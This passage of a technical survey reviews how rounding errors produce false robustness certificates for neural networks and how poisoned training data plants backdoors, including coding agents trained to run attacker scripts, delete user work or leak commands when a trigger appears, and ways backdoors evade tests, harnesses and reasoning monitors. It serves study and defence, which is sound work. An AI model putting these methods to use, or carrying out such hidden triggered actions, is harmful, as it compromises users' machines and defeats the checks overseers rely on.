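Ranges computed this way are safe but often too wide. Suppose two neurons both output a, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each neuron by linear functions of the network's input, so terms like these can cancel. A complete verifier such as MIPVerify describes the whole network with equations and inequalities, including a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that could be either on or off. An optimisation program then searches for the worst input.

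All these methods treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent, so results often have to be rounded. Modelling every rounding step exactly would make verification far slower, and the verifier often lacks the information needed to do it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual file formats for exchanging networks omit implementation details that change the output. The order of addition, for example, can matter because (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c) in floating point.

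### A neuron that detects where it runs

Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store 2^24 (16,777,216), but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. If a program adds 1 to 2^24, the exact result is halfway between the two, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0. Double precision keeps 53 digits, so the same calculation gives 1.

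A neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore outputs 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, whatever image the network receives. Changing the order of operations can also change the output. In single precision, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 is 1. Later layers can use the neuron's output to switch between normal and malicious behaviour. In real arithmetic the sum is always 1, so a verifier based on real arithmetic finds that the output never changes.

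### False certificates from rounding errors

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) first trained small classifiers, with no tampering, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. MIPVerify proved the digit classifier robust on 94.63% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To find false certificates, researchers dimmed a certified image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted variation of that image that came closest to changing the answer. In some cases the correct class led by less than the rounding error, and tiny random changes to the pixels were enough to reverse the result. The researchers tried this attack on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five ways of computing the convolutional layers in the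 machine-learning library PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On the 32 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 25 times against a fast graphics-card method with larger rounding errors and six times against another graphics-card method.

These failures are small in practical terms because the counterexamples lie at the very edge of the certified region, around images that the researchers had adjusted to produce them. CROWN, which is incomplete and therefore more conservative, certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the dimmed ones.

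The results are worse when the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard consider a buyer who accepts an untrusted network because a verifier has certified it. They designed a small network whose answer depends on whether one neuron's output exceeds 10^-7. In real arithmetic that neuron always outputs 0. CROWN certified the network, but it merges some layers to save time, so its calculations round differently from those of the running network. Jia and Rinard found inputs for which rounding pushed the neuron over the threshold in all five implementations. An attacker can add scaling to make the final scores look ordinary, and can replace the one suspiciously large constant with several modest scaling steps.

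The solver inside the verifier makes rounding errors too. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploited these errors to build networks that are less robust than the verifier calculates. Some contained backdoors, and the verifier reported that the network was robust on inputs that carried the trigger. The known remedy is for a verifier that works with ranges to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its own errors only widen the ranges.

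### Backdoors that the deployment environment activates

The next attack works even if the verifier handles its own rounding correctly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that in 2025 Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity planted backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as its precision or the order in which it adds numbers. With the same weights, one of their MNIST networks classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another, while random guessing would get about 10% right.

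The researchers tested ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Among the backdoors that depend on the order of addition, every configuration caught the easiest and missed the hardest. However, the hardest never activated in any environment the researchers tried. It shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantees, but it is weaker evidence of a practical threat than the precision backdoor, which did change the network's behaviour.

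A few tests on the chip in the car would also easily catch a network that fails on nearly every image. An attacker could avoid detection by making the environment switch only enable a second trigger, such as the white square on the stop sign. The network would then pass ordinary tests in both environments. The experiment did not test this combined attack, but the verifiers' guarantees do not rule it out.

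### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would produce in real arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. In some environments, the program can produce several outputs for one input, because a graphics card may add numbers in a different order each time.

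Their central proposition is that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. They prove this for interval analysis, which passes ranges from layer to layer, and for its variants. For example, a double-precision verifier computes the range [1, 1] for the switch neuron's sum, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. This is correct for the ideal network, but a car that uses single precision gets 0.

A verifier can match the car's precision and still miss its answer. A single-precision verifier that computes (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 also gets the range from 1 to 1, which excludes the car's answer of 0. If it follows the car's order and rounds outwards, it gets a range from 0 to 2, which contains that answer. An interval verifier can thus be practically sound for an environment if it repeats that environment's operations in the same order and format.

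A certifier rarely knows that order and cannot feasibly check every possibility. Ten numbers can be summed in 34,459,425 ways, counting every grouping, and a neuron in an image classifier may add thousands. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. A verifier can avoid checking each order by using one error bound that holds for all of them, but that bound must allow for the worst case, so the verifier certifies fewer inputs.

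### Verifying the program that runs

Jia and Rinard consider several repairs. The simplest is a safety margin, such as proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. They reject this because no fixed margin is guaranteed to be large enough, and an attacker who designs the network can enlarge its rounding errors. Solving the equations in exact arithmetic would fix the verifier, but the result would still apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. A more promising option is to restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced values, so that every implementation can round away its errors and reach the same result. Verifiers for networks whose weights and activations take only two values already work this way, though in 2020 researchers had studied such networks much less than ordinary ones.

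Manino and colleagues tested the most direct approach, verifying the network as a computer program. They wrote 912 verification problems in C, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance because they had either built each problem to have a known answer or checked every case. One problem concerns SoftSign, a function that never decreases in real arithmetic. In single precision it can decrease, a fault that a verifier for real arithmetic could not find. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, and a very slightly larger input gives about 0.93749994.

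In tests, eight software verifiers were correct on 11% of the problems on average and wrong on 3%. They gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of the verdicts they did give was wrong. Most could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent barely helped.

A proof about a neural network's C code covers rounding and the order of operations written in the program. It still relies on assumptions about memory and external math libraries, whose results can vary between systems. It also assumes that the compiler can be trusted, and backdoors that a compiler or compression step activates would need a separate check.

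### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's method trades some precision for speed and scale. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads by more than L × ε, then in real arithmetic no input change of length ε or less can change the answer. For example, with a lead of 2, an L of 4 and an ε of 0.3, the lead can't fall below 0.8.

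L usually overstates the network's sensitivity, so the unused part of the lead might absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that is formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic. On three honestly trained image classifiers, a search found false certificates, but only for radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. At the radii normally used for these models, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images found none.

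Murray then gave the attacker control of the weights. Starting from the MNIST model, Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the contribution again. The two changes nearly cancel in real arithmetic and leave L unchanged. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding such large values leaves rounding errors that the subtraction does not remove. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

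These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed other counterexamples. They are modest, at 0.25% of the certificates for MNIST and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. More importantly, formally verifying the certifier gave no protection, because the certifier correctly proved a property of the ideal network rather than of the network that actually ran.

Murray's replacement subtracts a bound on the rounding errors before it certifies an answer:

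m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m is the lead the floating-point network computes, E₁ bounds its rounding error at the original input, and E₂ bounds the error at any other input within distance ε. The method also checks that no intermediate number becomes too large for the format. It rejected every known false certificate and certified nothing at the normal radii for the three models with added constants.

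For models that had not been tampered with, the drop in the share of images with a certificate varied. On MNIST the share fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for one model, and four other models lost between about one and six percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but comparing the network's output with a double-precision run before deployment gave a tighter error bound and raised the share to 32.95%. Certification took between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after an initial calculation of at most a few minutes for each model.

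Murray compared the method with ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding. ERAN's single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of five image models. Even with a setting that underestimated rounding error, it could not reproduce most of its real-arithmetic certificates for three of the models. A certifier therefore has limited practical choice at this scale.

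Judging by the layer sizes, the networks in these tests range from 216,000 to roughly four million parameters. They are much larger than the programs of Manino and colleagues, but far smaller than the 138-million-parameter network in the 2026 verification contest. They are also simple in design, with only fully connected layers. Murray expects the theory to extend to some convolutional layers, but the current certifier does not cover them.

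The bound on each weighted sum holds for any order of addition, which protects these networks against the ordering attack. It does not cover a change of number format, so a certificate for single precision gives no assurance about a car that runs the network in half precision. The method certified nothing in half precision. Murray also assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately according to the usual standard. The theory therefore does not cover chips that fuse several operations into one or use special routines. TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, also departs from the assumed arithmetic by replacing the smallest numbers with zero. Because of this, Murray ran the models with other software, and offers an extension of the theory to cover arithmetic that does this.

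The proofs are in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. The results came from a separate Python certifier of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has formally verified. Its real-arithmetic core reproduced the outputs of Tobler's verified certifier on the three image models. This is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the new parts are correct.

### Proofs that a second program checks

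Verifiers are large programs, so they contain bugs, as the errors in the 2026 contest showed. One remedy is to have the verifier output its verdict with the steps behind it, so that a much smaller program can check those steps. The certifier then needs to trust only the checker. An attacker could still make the verifier reach a wrong verdict, as Zombori and colleagues did, but the checker should reject the faulty steps.

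*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system built in Lean, a proof checker similar to Rocq. Outside tools supply the bounds for each neuron, and the Lean program checks whether those bounds support the claimed property. The system uses one description of the network for training, execution and proof. This matters because converting between formats can silently change the network, for instance by changing how it handles the edges of an image. The verifier then issues a correct certificate for the wrong network.

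The tests were small. In one, a single-layer digit classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images of 8 by 8 pixels correctly, and the checker confirmed that 318 answers were robust to changes of 0.02 per pixel. On 30 questions about a larger MNIST network, the methods written in Lean proved at most six. An outside optimiser reported 13, but these count as proofs only after the Lean program has checked them.

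TorchLean includes a bit-exact model of single-precision arithmetic, but the model is very slow. One stage of designing a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic, compared with about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software. For speed, the checks on the MNIST network used the computer's own floating-point operations, whose behavior cannot be proved in Lean, so those results depend on hardware that the proof does not cover.

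George and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Code for graphics cards remains outside Lean, and their system records as an assumption that this code agrees with the formal description. The assumption can include the number format, rounding rule, order of addition and memory layout. A backdoor like the one Szász and colleagues built would work by making part of this assumption false. Writing the assumption down does not stop the attack, but it gives an auditor a list of things to check on the deployed machine, which an ordinary verifier's report does not provide.

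### Whether certified robustness provides security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, and that today's guarantees may amount to "security theater". Their first theorem is that a certificate does not show whether somebody has already tampered with the input. The guaranteed answer may be wrong for the image and for everything near it. In their extreme example, a classifier that always names the same class with 75% confidence gets a certificate for every input.

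The theorem is correct, but certificates are more useful than Cullen and colleagues suggest, because they protect against an attacker whose changes have a known limit. Suppose an attacker changes an image by at most 0.3 and this changes the network's answer. The original image then lies within 0.3 of the altered one and has a different answer, so a sound verifier cannot certify the altered image at a radius of 0.3. If it certifies an image at that radius, an attacker with this limit has not changed the network's answer, although the answer may have been wrong from the start.

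Attackers seldom stay within such a limit. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate for one measure of distance can guarantee little under another. Murray's radius of 0.3 for an MNIST image uses straight-line distance across 784 pixels. If an attacker changes every pixel equally, the certificate covers changes of only about 0.0107 per pixel, or less than three of the 255 brightness steps. Rotations and other geometric changes can move an image much further while leaving it easy to recognise. The white square on the stop sign in the earlier example also lies outside the certified radius.

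Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where to look for inputs that might change the model's answer. Jia and Rinard's experiments support this, since their attack used the verifier's output to find images close to failure. Cullen and colleagues recommend that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates. Like the secrecy that Valentin prefers, this restriction would hinder outsiders but not an insider, who can run the verifier privately.

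Their claim about security theatre has less support. They argue that words such as "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, but they present no study of users who did so. They acknowledge the counterargument that a partial guarantee still improves security. That seems right if the buyer has independent grounds to believe that the network is honest, because Murray found no false certificates for honest networks at the normal radii. The guarantees failed at those radii when the attacker could choose the weights. A buyer who relies on the certificate to decide whether to trust the supplier faces this risk, since the supplier could be the attacker.

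Cullen and colleagues also call for open certification software that outsiders can audit, modelled on projects in data privacy where researchers had discovered similar rounding attacks. Auditing would help with faults like those in the solver that Zombori and colleagues exploited. Tobler's certifier had passed a stricter test than an audit but still issued false certificates, because nobody had established that the deployed network computed in real arithmetic.

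## Experiments on poisoned training data

The rounding attacks need an attacker who can set a network's weights. A data supplier cannot set them directly, but can contribute examples that lead the developer's own training to the weights the attacker wants. The evidence that this works consists of experimental success rates on particular models, some of which depend heavily on details that a real attacker would not control.

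### Road signs and sleeper agents

The trigger on the stop sign comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In the paper's scenario, a customer sends a network design and a training set to an outside company, and accepts the trained weights only if they reach a target accuracy on images the customer held back. Because the customer fixes the design, the company can't add a second network to detect the trigger. Instead, it adds images with the trigger and a false label to the training set, so the original network learns to detect the trigger.

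Gu and colleagues made a classifier for US road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so the classifier would have passed an acceptance test.

BadNets also considers a customer who downloads a finished network and retrains it for a new task. After retraining on Swedish road signs, the network was on average 25% less accurate on images with the trigger. A general fall in accuracy gives an attacker less control than a chosen wrong answer and is much less useful. But part of the fault had passed into the retrained model, even though its new owner could show clean data and an accurate training log.

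In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave another. They then applied the standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Safety training corrects only the behaviour it provokes, so it misses a backdoor if the trigger never appears during training. Microsoft cites the result as a reason to develop new defences.

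Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) with full control of the data. They did not show that an outsider could do the same through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text that developers mostly collect from the public web.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, typically 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two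 smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each pairing of model size and data amount, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each setup with three random starts, making 72 models in total.

The researchers tried to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably broken text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

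The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the 600-million-parameter model the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as large, and the attack worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

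If attackers had to poison a constant percentage of the training data, larger training sets would be harder to attack. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest training set would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. If attackers need only a constant number of documents, their work stays the same as the training set grows, and they have more places to hide the documents. A certificate that 99.99% of the training text came from vetted sources would therefore not rule out this attack, because the remaining 0.01% of 260 billion tokens is 26 million, about 62 times what the attack used.

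In smaller experiments, the researchers resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the switch.

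The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The backdoor made a model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor.

The models in the study were far from finished products. When the researchers kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. Nor did they test behaviour more complicated than gibberish, a change of language or compliance with a request. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, goes beyond this evidence when it states as a general finding that success depends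 on the number of poisoned samples.

### General damage follows the share

The constant count is a result about backdoors. An attacker who simply wants to make a model worse faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models, one clean and one with a larger share of randomly corrupted text than backdoor studies use. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

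Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted numbers. Both changed with model size and training time.

The exponent a was unexpectedly not a whole number. Honest training ends near a minimum of the loss, and a small amount of poison shifts that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Because a smooth loss is flat at its minimum, it should rise with ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the loss varies smoothly with ε. They attribute the lower exponents to rare examples that carry much of the information. In a simplified regression model, where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of variables, and 2 − 2/q if examples are far more plentiful.

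The exponent determines how much a filter helps. When q is 4, the two formulas give exponents of 2/3 and 3/2. A filter that removes 99% of the poison would then cut the damage by a factor of about 22 or 1,000, respectively, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case. The link between this regression model and language models is a hypothesis.

These results are compatible with Souly and colleagues' findings because the two studies measure different things. Crude poisoning lowers a model's quality on ordinary text, which a tester can see. A backdoor needs far less poison and can work without changing the model's score on ordinary text.

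### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied the two questions left open in 2025, survival and complexity. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned each into an agent, a model whose output another program executes as commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three clean stages: fine-tuning on good answers, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

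Some poisoned documents were transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact, in what looked like a manual page or a note about a software update. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request could include.

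With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, documents that stated the connection, and the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. For the punctuation trigger, the two figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues prefer the second measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times. That is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success, but it makes the attack sound more dependable than it is.

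The attack succeeded more often on larger models. By the 32-attempt measure, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. All three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents, which fits the idea that larger models need fewer examples. The middle model's figure is an average of three training runs that varied widely, ending between 24.4% and 83.5%.

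The transcripts, which look most like an attack, worked poorly, reaching only 3.2% on the largest model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned response more easily than a learned fact. If so, the more effective poison is also harder to recognise in a dataset.

A backdoor can become stronger after a model is certified partway through training. With the file-path trigger, the attack's average success rate on the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples, because the model was learning how to issue commands. A test of the base model would have understated the danger, and an accurate record showing that all later data were clean would not have revealed the increase.

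Ordinary tests also failed to reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. None of the poisoned agents issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests, and on matched prompts without the trigger they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples.

These results do not replicate the figure of 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with the punctuation trigger, in one training run each. The 32-attempt success rate was 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Since less poison should not work better, the difference is probably noise. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used. That amount reliably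 produced gibberish in the earlier study but hardly ever produced a command in this one. The later study tested a harder behaviour, used a different kind of trigger and included a full course of post-training, so nobody can yet say which of these made the difference.

### Coding agents and downloaded models

An attacker who wants to reach coding agents can tamper with the later stages of training instead of poisoning web data. In *Trained to betray*, a post from Microsoft's security researchers, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Three of them also worked on a detailed experiment published the same month in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as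 an improved version, but has no control over who uses it or how.

The researchers used two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 records of a larger model solving coding tasks correctly. They added copies in which the trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, such as a file. In these copies, the agent responded by deleting the user's work, installing a hook that leaked the user's commands, or opening a connection for the attacker. They also included the clean original of each poisoned record so the model would learn to react to the trigger and not to its surroundings. The model issued the malicious step in the same structured format as any legitimate action, and the software around it, called the harness, executed it.

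The backdoor worked in unfamiliar projects only when the researchers added many poisoned records relative to the clean ones. Syros and colleagues placed the trigger in five well-known open-source projects that the models had not seen in training. With the leaking hook, the attack never succeeded in those projects when the poisoned records amounted to 10% of the clean ones or less, although it sometimes succeeded on tasks like those in training. The 10% rate meant about 240 poisoned records, close to Souly's 250. Across all three payloads, average success ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% at a rate of 25%, and from 84.1% to 94.8% at 50%.

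Including reasoning in the poisoned records mattered even more. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the records contained sentences that identified the trigger and called for a response to it. When the researchers left those sentences out, the attack's success rate in the unseen projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Pairing a trigger with an action without that reasoning, as earlier attacks on agents had done, almost never worked in new projects.

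Poisoned fine-tuning also reduced the models' performance, which could have revealed the attack. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software faults, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 40.9%. On a second benchmark of terminal tasks, the same training raised the model's score from 24.1% to 35.6%, above the clean original's 31.0%. The attack success rate also rose slightly, to 96.2%.

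Syros and colleagues conclude that this step recovers most or all of the lost performance, which is true of the smaller model. The larger model recovered only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded. With those runs included, its SWE-bench score was 54.3% before the attack, 47.4% after poisoning and 47.3% at the end. A buyer with a trustworthy score for the original model might notice the drop.

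Testing without the trigger would also have missed the backdoor in most of the models, because they never took the malicious action unless the trigger was present. Further training on honest tasks, which a cautious buyer might try as a remedy, did not remove the backdoor. It also worked in other harnesses. Models poisoned with records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, attacked in 74% and 77% of trials in a harness called Pi, and in 37.3% and 63.0% of trials in OpenAI's Codex.

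The researchers then made the attack depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. With the tool present, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. Without the tool, or in Pi, it never succeeded, even though the trigger was present. An evaluator who knew the exact trigger but tested the model in a simplified harness could have certified it as safe.

The attack is vulnerable to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because the model clearly acknowledges the trigger there before it acts. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models' visible reasoning looks innocent, and they think attackers might combine the two methods.

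### Poison aimed at the certificate

In all these attacks, the model does something harmful while its test results look normal. An attacker can also target the guarantee itself. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) tried to shrink the certified radius for one class of images. They made barely visible changes to training images and left every label correct. They chose the changes by solving a nested optimisation problem, in which the inner problem simulates the victim's training and the outer problem minimises the resulting classifier's average radius. On the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, this cut the average certified radius of the target class by more than 30%, even when the victim used training methods designed to enlarge it.

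In the earlier example of randomised smoothing, 99% of the noisy copies voted for the right class, and the certified radius was about 1.16. The vote only has to fall to about 95% to cut that radius by 30%, to about 0.81. The classifier still gives the right answer by a wide margin, so a test of accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

The certificates are still correct after this attack. The certifier reports that the network is less robust, and a carmaker that requires a minimum radius for stop signs would reject it. The attack does harm if the carmaker has no such minimum or publishes only an average over all 43 classes, because a weak result for one class would barely change the average.

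*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023) describes an attack on systems that run a certifier during use. Such a system acts on an answer only if the certifier can guarantee it, and otherwise uses a fallback, such as a human operator or a safe stop. The attack poisons the training data so that a trigger in the input prevents the certifier from guaranteeing the answer. In the worst case, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to force the fallback on every input with the trigger.

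The certifier again works as designed. In the road-sign system, a sticker that makes the car stop or call for its driver is less dangerous than one that makes it read a stop sign as a speed limit, but it still lets an attacker halt cars at a chosen place. A proof that the certifier is sound does not address this attack, and the defences the researchers tried were insufficient.

### Mathematical limits on what poison can do

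The same three researchers then tried to extend the proof back to the training data. *FullCert* (2024) replaces each training value that an attacker might have altered with a range, then trains the model on these ranges. This yields a range for every weight and, for a given input, a range for every output. If the correct class scores highest across all the output ranges, no poisoning within the stated limit could have changed the answer.

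As with verifiers for finished networks, the ranges are often too wide, and here the excess can grow at every training step. Suppose training moves a single weight w towards a label y by the rule

new w = w − 0.1 × (w − y),

and the attacker can shift y by up to 0.1. The weight can never end up more than 0.1 from its honest value, because each step also pulls it back. A method that treats the two occurrences of w as unrelated misses this. It widens the error range by a tenth at every step and then adds 0.01. After 100 steps it allows an error of about 1,378.

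*FullCert* demonstrated the approach on small networks and two easy tasks: separating two groups of points in a plane and telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. *BiCert* (2024), a successor from the same researchers, describes each training step as an optimisation problem that keeps track of such connections, so the ranges can shrink again. This gives tighter guarantees but takes more computation. Both methods are far too slow for a network with billions of weights.

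Voting can limit the effect of poisoned data without tracking the training process. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies each input by a vote among the models. One inserted example can affect only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning class leads by more than 2n votes, n inserted examples cannot overturn it, whatever they contain. This guaranteed the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

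The method works for networks of any size, but its drawback is that it splits the training data among many models. A guarantee against 250 documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. If 500 models split the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly's largest model, each would get about half a billion, less than a tenth of what the smallest model in that study received, and would perform poorly.

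### Filtering and the reach of real attackers

Most developers rely on filters instead. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch almost all the poison because a small amount is enough for an attack to succeed. But in their tests with the punctuation trigger, using a tenth as much poison lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%, so a filter that missed one poisoned document in ten would have stopped most of the attack. This result rests on single training runs and on the weaker of the two triggers.

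In the 2025 results, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have been sufficient. But attackers can submit more documents to allow for losses. If they submitted 10,000, the filter would have to remove 99% of them. At 1,680 tokens per document, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents, and a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would discard about 155,000 good ones. A developer could do without those documents, but having people read them all would cost too much.

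Whether a filter detects poisoned data depends on the data's form. Long runs of random tokens are easy to spot. Documents that plainly state a false fact are harder to spot, although Hu's all lead to the same web address, which a search for repeated commands could find. Souly and colleagues cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to give a certain response to a prompt when neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training text. A search for the trigger would not find such data, and data meant to give a model a hidden loyalty may contain no fixed string.

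Souly and colleagues note that defenders act after the attacker. The attacker must commit to the poisoned examples before the developer inspects the data and the model, so the developer can use methods the attacker did not foresee. The developer has this advantage only if it has kept the data.

Poisoning web data appears affordable. The 2026 survey cites an estimate that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. The method works because such datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever takes over an address can change what later users download. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which is about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. That share exceeds the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues needed for their strongest result.

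These estimates concern access to the raw data, while the laboratory counts cover only documents that the model trains on. If only one planted page in a hundred survived collection, removal of duplicates and filtering, an attacker would need 25,000 pages to deliver 250. That is still feasible for someone who generates text automatically, as Hu and colleagues did. Delivering their 500,000 documents at the same rate would require 50 million, a much larger operation.

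For poisoning fine-tuning data, the attacker's position matters more than the cost of the attack. In the most successful *Kerkoporta* mixture, poisoned records made up a quarter of all training examples, counting the matching clean copies in the total. A contractor who supplies a small part of a company's data could not reach that share, and would also have to get records with openly malicious reasoning past a reviewer. An attacker who publishes a finished model can choose the poison rate, and users who download the model never see the data.

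## Experiments on benchmarks that carry poisoned data

A data supplier can poison a model only if a developer trains on the supplier's data, and benchmarks give developers a reason to do so. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. High scores are worth money to developers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's commercial adoption correlates with its rank on leaderboards, which are public tables of models ordered by score.

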